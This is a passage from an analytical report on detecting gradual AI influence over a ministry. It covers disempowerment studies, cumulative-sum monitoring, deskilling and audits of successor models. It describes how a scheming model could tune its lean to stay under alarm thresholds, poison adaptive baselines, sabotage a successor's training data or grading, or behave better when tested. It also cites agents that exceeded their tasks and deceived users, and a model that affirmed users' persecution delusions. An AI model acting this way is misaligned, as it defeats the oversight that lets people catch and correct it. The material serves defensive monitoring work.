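In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai for signs of disempowerment. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the land is only scrub, press them into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

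It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion.

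In a mild case involving actions, a person asks Claude whether to send a message now but still makes the decision. In a moderate case, the person regularly hands over significant decisions to Claude, and in a severe case they do so across many parts of their life. The approximate rates come from Anthropic's own account of the study.

| What the AI could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
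| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are disturbing, and in some of them Claude confirmed users' beliefs that governments or relatives were secretly persecuting them. For gradual influence, though, the rate of moderate delegation of actions matters more. It was about 50 times the rate of severe delegation, the rarest category in the table, and exceeded the moderate rates for beliefs and values.

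About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. Anthropic puts the rate for legal and government topics at about 3 per cent.

The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret after sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted action in 0.018 per cent of conversations and of distorted belief in 0.048 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

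### How far to trust the ratings

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time, although one level is a large error on a four-level scale. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe.

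The rates for the rarest categories are the least certain. A rate of 1 in 6,000 is about 250 conversations, so Opus could have produced that figure by wrongly giving a severe rating to 1 in 440 of the conversations it saw. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule out that error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. Mrinank Sharma, who designed and ran all the analysis, and Miles McCain listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and Claude models rated the conversations. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, came from outside the company and had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers published their prompts, so another developer could run the same ratings on its own traffic, but outsiders cannot rerun them on these conversations. In the study's favour, the results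 are unflattering to Anthropic, and *Who's in Charge?* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

The study measures effects on users, not a model's intentions. A severe rating could result from a scheming model, a model that flatters people, or a user determined to be told what to do. Anthropic favours the last two explanations, stressing that users asked for these answers and voluntarily gave up their judgement, and that Claude went along.

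Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give a reason to doubt that the choice was so free. Research on social media suggests that people choose content partly because of what they have already seen, so a repeated choice does not prove an independent preference. A user's next question may likewise partly reflect the assistant's earlier answers. Sharma and colleagues could not test this across conversations because they looked at each one separately.

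Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's script or moral verdict, but it stayed high when they appeared to have acted on a false belief. A developer that trains on user approval could therefore unintentionally reinforce disempowering behavior.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a belief. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't strongly encourage such answers, but won't eliminate them either.

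These ratings would not detect the ministry's 52–48 lean, because the screening model discards technical work such as code review and the scales measure patterns visible within one conversation. The study is more useful to the ministry as an example of how to measure something over time.

### The rise in 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so the researchers couldn't sample earlier years. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. This gave them 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 in every month except the last.

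The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Chance can't explain the rise. If the true rate is 5 per cent, an estimate from a sample of 43,000 will usually be within about a tenth of a percentage point of it, so a monthly check could have detected a fairly small increase almost immediately.

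The increase is much harder to explain. It began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and the new models alone should have caused a sudden jump. Conversations about personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change of topics can't fully explain the increase. Users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles. Or better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. This would fit with the rise in the overall thumbs-up rate from 75.7 to 83.7 per cent in a year.

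The researchers rated all fourteen months using the same version of Claude and the same instructions, a practice worth copying. If they had used the newest model each month, a change in the ratings might have reflected only a change of rater. An institution that wants to do this needs to keep the old records or the old rater, preferably both.

Li and colleagues warn that a search for slow harm can become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, because it relies on a long history of what people said. To limit this risk, the ministry could keep only monthly counts for each office and a small, secure sample of full records. However, it then could not re-rate most old cases if it later found a better method.

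### Five figures the ministry could track

An audit of influence needs figures that describe the arrangement around the model as well as the model's answers.

| Figure | How the ministry could measure it | Who measures it now |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions delegated | Share of drafts that officials sign unchanged | Sharma and colleagues, roughly, for consumer conversations |
| Overrides by people | Share of the model's proposals that officials reject | Anthropic, for interruptions of its programming agent |
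| Advice favouring the developer | A fixed set of purchasing questions, asked again with the suppliers' names swapped | Apparently nobody, as a regular public series |
| Credentials held | Live keys and permissions on the first of each month | Banks are tightening their controls, but publish no counts |
| Time needed to remove the model | A yearly drill that switches the model off in one job | Nobody routinely; the Pentagon's seven months is one reading |

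Some of these are easy to misread. A drop in overrides, for example, could mean that the model has improved or that officials have stopped reading its drafts. The ministry can tell the two apart by planting known errors in a few drafts each month and counting how many the officials catch. If they override the model less often but catch as many planted errors as before, the model has probably improved.

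Advice that favours the developer needs the most care, because the developer's product may be the best choice. Swapping the product names between the descriptions helps, because if the model recommends its developer's product under either description, the description cannot be the reason. The questions should also cover choices that would leave more work to the model, since a model can gain influence without mentioning its developer.

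Records of individual incidents can't replace audits of long-term trends. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps a database called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By June 2026, it listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived people about it. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

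The count is weak evidence about trends. METR chose 18 of the cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests because they were interesting. Another 21 come from documents Anthropic published, so a company that reports more will seem to have more problems. The database also covers only agents that clearly defied their users, so gradual accumulation of influence would never appear in it.

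### Adding up small deviations

Once the ministry has a monthly figure, it needs a rule for when to worry. The obvious rule is to raise an alarm when a single reading is unusually far from the baseline. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x(t) is how far this period's reading lies above the baseline, in standard deviations (the typical random variation between periods). Subtracting the allowance k each period keeps ordinary noise from building up in the running total S. S never falls below zero, so a long run of low readings can't offset a later rise.

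Suppose k is 0.25 and four readings are 0.6, −0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. The total goes from 0.35 to 0, then to 0.65 and 0.80. None of these readings would attract attention alone, but if most later readings are also slightly high, the total will keep climbing.

If the true level rises by 0.5 and stays there, the total grows by about 0.25 per period on average. With h at 8, the alarm comes after about 29 periods. A rule that triggers on a single reading above 3 takes about 161 periods to detect the same shift. The comparison is fair because each rule gives roughly one false alarm in 740 periods when nothing has changed.

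| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single reading above 3 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 741 periods | 738 periods |
| 0.25 | 336 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

For a large, sudden shift the single-reading rule is slightly faster, so an institution that fears both kinds should run both.

The ministry's four jobs together produce about 100 close calls a month. In a sample of that size, the share decided in the model's favor has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points by chance, so a 52–48 lean is a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. The single-reading rule would take about 215 months, or 18 years, to detect that shift, while the cumulative sum would take about 40 months.

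That is only a little better than the four years of records that a one-off test would need, but the ministry can shorten the wait if it accepts more false alarms. With h at 4, the test would detect the lean in about 17 months and raise a false alarm roughly once every six years. An investigation every six years that finds nothing seems acceptable.

These calculations assume that each month's noise is independent of the previous month's. If a busy season pushes several months up together, the total can reach h even when nothing is wrong, so the ministry would have to adjust for the season first.

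### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Many monitoring systems compare each reading with a recent average so that they adapt as conditions change, but this can hide a slow change. Suppose that the model's influence drifts upwards by 0.01 standard deviations per period and the ministry compares each reading with the average of the previous 30. That average lags by 15.5 periods, so the gap stays at about 0.16 standard deviations. This is less than k, so the total tends to fall back to zero. Any alarm would be due to chance and would look like a false alarm.

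After 100 periods the influence has risen by one standard deviation, but the gap is still 0.16, and it would be the same after 1,000 periods. Against a fixed baseline, the drift exceeds k after 25 periods and the total passes 8 by about period 65, even without noise.

Computer security researchers have long known about this weakness. Some intrusion detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and retrain on recent traffic. An attacker can add a little unusual traffic before each retraining, so that the detector accepts slightly more as normal each time. Researchers have shown that this slow poisoning can eventually make a detector miss the real attack, without ever causing a suspicious jump in traffic.

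The attacker in that research acts deliberately, but even unintended drift at the ministry would move a recent average in the same way.

The period the ministry uses as its baseline matters as much as keeping the baseline fixed. If it uses the model's first year, a model that was biased from the first day will always look normal. A better baseline is how officials decided similar cases before the model arrived. A ministry that no longer has those records could ask several officials to decide a sample of old cases without seeing the model's answers, though officials who have worked with the model for years may have absorbed some of its habits.

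### Updates and outside changes

After each model update, the ministry should run the old and new models on the same set of past cases, record the difference, and carry the original baseline forward. Every update may shift the figures for harmless reasons, but if each yearly update added 0.2 standard deviations and the ministry started a new baseline each time, five updates would add a full standard deviation without triggering an alarm. Counts of credentials or unchanged drafts don't need this comparison, because they describe the ministry and mean the same thing whichever model it uses.

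Social changes, such as staff cuts or a new law, could also lead officials to delegate more, even if the model behaved exactly as before. Comparing them with officials in offices that use another developer's model can help separate these causes. If delegation rises just as fast in those offices, the first model is unlikely to be specifically responsible, but a rise only where one model is used would justify a closer look at that model. Sharma and colleagues had no such comparison group, since all their conversations were with Claude.

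Li and colleagues describe how easily a pattern over time can mislead. They cite a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignments made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but lonelier people may have used it more. The ministry could learn more by randomly choosing which offices use the model for a given job and comparing them with the other offices a year later.

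Averages can also hide what happens to a minority. Li and colleagues cite a study by Beyens and colleagues in which teenagers' social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest. At the ministry, one office could come to depend on the model completely while the overall average barely moved.

Tracking each office separately would show this but would produce more false alarms. Five figures in each of ten offices make 50 series, and with h at 8 there would be a false alarm in one series or another about every 15 months. To get back to one every 740 months, the ministry would have to raise h to nearly 16, and detecting a shift of 0.5 would then take about 60 months instead of 29. A sensible compromise is to watch the totals strictly and treat an alarm from one office only as a reason to look at that office.

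### Models that behave differently when measured

OpenAI's experiments, described earlier, suggest that models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. A trend audit can partly avoid this by using records of ordinary work. Claude had no test to recognise in the December conversations, because the researchers chose them afterwards. A model could more easily recognise the set of purchasing questions as a test, so the ministry should mix those questions into real work.

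The rater is another weak point. If a developer uses one of its models to rate conversations with related models, a hidden aim they share could affect both the behaviour and the ratings. A second rater from another developer would help, but models from different companies can make the same errors, so people should also check a random sample.

A scheming model could try to avoid triggering the alarm. If the ministry's model knew the settings, it could reduce its lean to 51–49, and the average wait for an alarm with h at 8 would grow from 40 months to nearly ten years. But it would gain influence from those decisions half as fast. Software that the model can neither read nor edit should do the calculation, so that the model would at least have to guess the settings.

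### What to do when the alarm goes off

Auditors can learn from an alarm that a figure has moved and roughly when, but not why. Investigators of a sudden incident have much more evidence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, The Decoder reported. A slow rise in delegation has no first action to find. METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of AI incidents, and an alarm from a trend audit should lead to a similar inquiry.

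The comparisons described earlier, with a copy that has no stored notes and with another developer's model, can help show whether the cause is the notes or training. If neither comparison shows a difference and officials have stopped reading, the problem is in how the office works.

The ministry can act before it knows which of the three explanations is right. It could let some permissions expire early, send more borderline decisions to officials and stop giving the model new jobs, since these steps make sense under all three. They don't assume the model has done anything wrong, and the ministry can undo them if the alarm turns out to be false. Li and colleagues likewise favour reversible safeguards for now and want stronger evidence before anyone imposes harsher limits.

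The ministry should write these responses down in the model's first year, together with k, h and the baseline. Otherwise, officials who have come to rely on the model could easily find a reason to adjust the baseline instead of acting on an alarm.

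## Keeping people able to do critical work: the Polish colonoscopy study

If an audit shows that the transport ministry's model has gained too much influence, the ministry can take work back from it only if officials still know how to do it. If they don't, they will also struggle to judge the model's drafts, and a model they suspect may stay in place because the ministry still has to issue permits. Deskilling, the loss of a human ability through reliance on a machine, therefore makes influence harder to remove, which would benefit a scheming model even if it did nothing to bring this about.

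The ministry needs officials who can decide appeals themselves, find mistakes in the model's decisions, and take over a full queue at short notice. These abilities can fade separately. An official who still decides appeals well might be unable to take over on the first morning without the model, because the model managed the files and no official knows where they are.

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from medicine.

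### Four clinics in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor works. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still examined many patients without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from about three months before the centres introduced the AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre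 after its introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

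The last row of the table is also worrying, because even with the AI on, the doctors did no better than before it arrived. Someone who saw only the second and third rows would conclude that the AI added about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may have happened in earlier research. A review of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points, but part of that gain could be because doctors in those trials did worse than usual when the AI was off.

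### What else could explain the fall

The centres did not adopt AI at randomly chosen times, and other things changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

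The doctors may also have missed mostly minor growths. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six, though these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The reviewers found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

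Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. That would be just as bad for the patient being examined, but the doctors might recover quickly once they stopped expecting help.

A Norwegian trial offers some support for this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

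Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, noting that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But their trial doesn't rule out a smaller lasting loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The trial also would not have detected a loss limited to polyps under 5 millimetres.

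Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues were more cautious, because the experience doctors gain over three years could hide a loss of skill.

There is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence that experienced people do worse without AI while they are still used to having it, and little evidence that the loss lasts. An official who has relied on the model for a year may therefore do badly on the first day without it but recover soon afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this on office work.

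### Programmers who learned with AI

A ministry can also lose an ability through staff turnover, even if no official forgets anything. Suppose some officials learned to decide appeals before the ministry adopted the model. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year, only about a third will be left after five years, and their replacements will have learned the job using the model.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn under those conditions. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

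The programmers with AI averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with about 65 per cent for the others. (The paper gives the gap as 17 per cent, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15.) The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. The gap was largest on debugging, which involves finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them.

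Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published its own account of the results, even though they are unfavorable to a company that sells coding assistants. The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
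| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find or check their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, much like the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. These groups are small, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so those who scored well may have been keener to learn.

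*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other experiments. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But Contractor and Reyes, who studied 211 people, found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains came mostly from people who asked for explanations.

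The ministry could therefore have new officials decide each training case before they see the model's answer, and then ask the model to explain any difference. These experiments measured learning only minutes or days later, so it is unknown whether this keeps people competent over a career.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, though only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer turned off.

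The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding on the next step. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 attempts, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. None of them practised this older kind of navigation. The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail, and pilots often had trouble recognising the failures. Pilots' performance on the mental tasks was linked to how much their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

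A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar split among pilots who stopped flying for four months. This is bad news for the ministry, because deciding appeals is almost entirely a thinking task.

Aviation authorities respond mainly by encouraging practice. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines to have pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically. Europe's aviation safety agency (EASA) revised its advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but airlines don't have to follow it. The FAA has also cautioned against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The ministry has no such evidence for office work, so any quota it sets should be provisional.

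The four main studies leave a large gap.

| Study | Doing the task | Judging AI output | Taking over in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes, on days without AI | No | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, after AI use ended | No | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | No, only knowledge of the library | Partly, through debugging and code reading | No |
| Casner and colleagues | Yes, in a simulator | No | Partly, through unannounced failures |

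None of these studies measured how many errors people caught in real AI output, which the ministry's officials have to check every day. The ministry would have to measure that itself.

### Practice, tests and enough staff

Suppose the ministry receives 60 appeals a day. One official can sign off on 60 of the model's drafts a day but can decide only 12 appeals without the model.

Scheduled work without AI takes more staff time than it first appears. If officials decide six of every 60 appeals unaided, those six take half a working day and the other 54 take nine-tenths of one. The total is 1.4 days instead of 1, or 40 per cent more. In return, the ministry gets practice for its staff and a steady supply of human decisions to compare with the model's. Software should choose the cases at random, because officials would otherwise pick the easy ones.

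The Polish study suggests that regular unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. Officials may concentrate harder if they know someone will check their unaided decisions and tell them the results.

The ministry should also test each official every year on old appeals with agreed answers, and make sure nobody gets help. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after explicit warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers solved the problem only by switching to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

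Minimum staffing is the most expensive measure, and probably the easiest to cut when budgets are tight. With the model, one official can handle all the appeals. If the ministry kept only that official and then lost the model, the backlog would grow by 48 appeals a day. After seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude, it would reach roughly 7,200.

Keeping five officials would prevent any backlog, but the ministry could keep fewer if they handled only urgent cases. If 30 of the 60 daily appeals have legal deadlines, three officials could decide them all, and a fourth would cover illness and holidays. The ministry could give these officials other work most of the time, but it should count toward the minimum only those who passed the latest unaided test.

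### A drill with the model switched off

A yearly drill checks whether practice, tests and staffing would be enough if the model had to be removed. Administrators cancel the model's credentials for appeals work for five working days, without telling the appeals staff the date beforehand. This works better than asking staff not to use the model, because it also exposes software that depends on the model. The two systems that the model tied to its own interface might fail on the first morning. Administrators also block other chatbots, and an observer records everything that stops working.

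Some of the testing happens in the month before, so that it doesn't compete with live appeals.

| Ability | Test | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Four officials decide 100 old appeals without AI | At least 90 right |
| Judging the model's work | Officials review normal drafts, 20 of which contain planted errors | At least 16 errors caught |
| Taking over | Officials handle live appeals for five days without the model | First appeal decided within two hours, no deadline missed, and at least 40 appeals a day from the third day |

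A pass mark of 90 separates good offices from poor ones fairly well. An office that gets 95 per cent of appeals right would pass about 99 times in 100, and one that gets 85 per cent right would pass about one time in ten. The other marks are starting points, and the ministry should adjust them to match what its staff could do before they had the model.

If officials are about to miss a deadline, administrators switch the model back on and the office fails the drill. The office then gives the model no new jobs until its staff pass a repeat drill. Staff can pass a week-long drill by working late and putting off the hard cases, so an occasional drill should last a month.

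Organisations already run similar drills for other technology. Many hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their electronic records fail. Google's engineers have described deliberately taking down Chubby, an internal service that other programs relied on, if it had been too reliable over a quarter, so they could find programs that couldn't work without it before a real failure. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for the Americas, recommends training pilots to return to manual flying when automation fails. Banks, as described earlier, are testing backups for their AI agents. None of these examples shows that an office can resume making judgements it has left to a language model for years, but they show that deliberate interruptions can be a normal part of running a critical service.

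### When practice does harm

Having people work without AI can harm those the work is meant to serve. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up one side of the argument over the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The expert said the other side might answer that a biased AI left unsupervised could make mistakes on a massive scale.

The Norwegian results suggest a way to limit the harm to patients when doctors practise without AI. AI made no clear difference to what experienced doctors found, so their patients would probably lose little if those doctors sometimes worked without it. The less experienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI, so they could do more of their unaided practice on recordings. Pilots practise in simulators for the same reason, and ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA, wants airlines to formally assess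 the risks of manual practice on real flights. At the ministry, officials can practise on old appeals. For live appeals, an official can decide first and then compare the decision with the model's before sending anything out.

People have also given up many skills without regret. A speaker quoted by The Hospitalist said that society has mostly benefited from machines that deskill people, but that no earlier machine could deskill "our attention, our creativity, and our reason". The ministry doesn't need to preserve every skill. Its officials can forget how to format a permit, as long as they can still judge whether an appeal should succeed.

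The harder objection is that human skill may stop being a useful check once AI is far better than people. A chess grandmaster can no longer tell which of two strong programs has chosen the better move. Christiano's point about overseers who can no longer outthink their systems implies the same.

How soon this matters depends on the job. People can check some results they couldn't produce themselves. A laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma even if no doctor would have spotted it, but this doesn't reveal growths that the AI left unmarked. In the ministry's close calls, even a far more capable model couldn't give a better answer, because the issue is whose preferences decide. Officials can keep making those choices however capable the model becomes.

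Removing a model also requires only that people can do the job acceptably, even if the model does it better. But if going back to human performance would cause many deaths, few institutions would switch the AI off on a suspicion. They could instead rehearse switching to another developer's model, but staff who can't judge either model would have to trust the second for much the same reasons they trusted the first.

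## Checking how a successor was trained: audits for sabotage and hidden aims

When the transport ministry replaces its model with a newer one from the same developer, the old model may have helped make the new one. The ministry's old model graded practice answers. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to write research code, generate training data, monitor AI agents on its own systems and assess whether new models are aligned. Each of these tasks gives a misaligned model a different way to affect its successor.

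| The old model's job | What a misaligned model could do | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | Weaken a filter or a safety test with what looks like a bug | The history of code changes |
| Generating training data | Write examples that teach its own habits | The data, if someone knows what to look for |
| Grading answers | Score some kinds of answer slightly higher | Totals over many grades |
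| Assessing the new model | Overlook faults that resemble its own | A second assessor's results |

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company produced these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so a fault in Claude could affect both the work and the estimate of Claude's share of it.

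### Why a replacement may change little

Rotation achieves little if the successor shares the old model's lean, and the successor could even lean further than the old model that graded its practice answers. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, the old model prefers the one that suggests delegating 52 times in 100. Training pushes the successor towards answers that score better, and among equally good answers, those that suggest delegating score better on average. With enough training on those grades alone, the successor might suggest delegating nearly every time. In practice, training stops well before that and other data push the successor in other directions, so its lean could be smaller or larger than the old model's.

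If each new model's lean is 0.8 times its predecessor's, a lean of 2 percentage points shrinks to about 0.7 after five generations. If the ratio is 1.2, the lean grows to about 5 points, a 55–45 split. Nobody appears to have measured this ratio in a real training pipeline.

The developer can detect such a bias much sooner than the ministry can, because it collects far more comparisons between evenly matched answers. If the old model graded 100,000 of these pairs with the same bias as the ministry's model, it would prefer the answer that suggests delegating 52,000 times. An unbiased grader would prefer it about 50,000 times, give or take 300. But the developer would find this difference only if someone thought to check for suggestions to delegate, among thousands of other features that a grader might favour.

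People could also plant a hidden aim deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups*, the Forethought paper discussed earlier, warned that conspirators could give a model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the term "principal" for the person or organisation that such a loyalty benefits. It notes that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Investigators can search for loyalty to a specific principal, but they have no such target when a misaligned aim has emerged by accident.

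Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note its author calls rough, describes how a secretly loyal model could tamper with development, once AI does nearly all AI research, so that every later model has the same loyalty. Forethought expects this to become potentially catastrophic only when models match human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the same point about a misaligned model that acts for itself. They think current models would have plenty of opportunity to tamper with a successor in this way but probably lack the ability.

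### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing suspicious examples from the data that the old model generates may not be enough to stop inheritance, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 and called subliminal learning.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment in four steps. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They then have the teacher do an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of numbers. Next, they train a "student" model on those numbers, and finally they ask the student about animals. The student often shares the teacher's preference, even though its training data never mentioned cats.

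Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student came from the same base model, the general-purpose model that a developer later trains for particular uses. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their mathematical explanation was that if two models start from the same weights, a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's on any data also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other respects.

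In later work, the shared base appears helpful to transfer but not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of research models.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
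|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Transfer between unrelated models occurred but was usually weak. It was also weaker across models in a second family, though the gap was smaller. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the effect depends partly on features specific to one model.

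However, a developer can also train a student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, which contain much more information than the words alone. When Tang and colleagues did this, teacher-student pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so changing the base model may give less protection than the table suggests.

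The effect is also uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it in two model families but found essentially none in a third, Ministral, and nobody yet knows why. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all of a model's weights.

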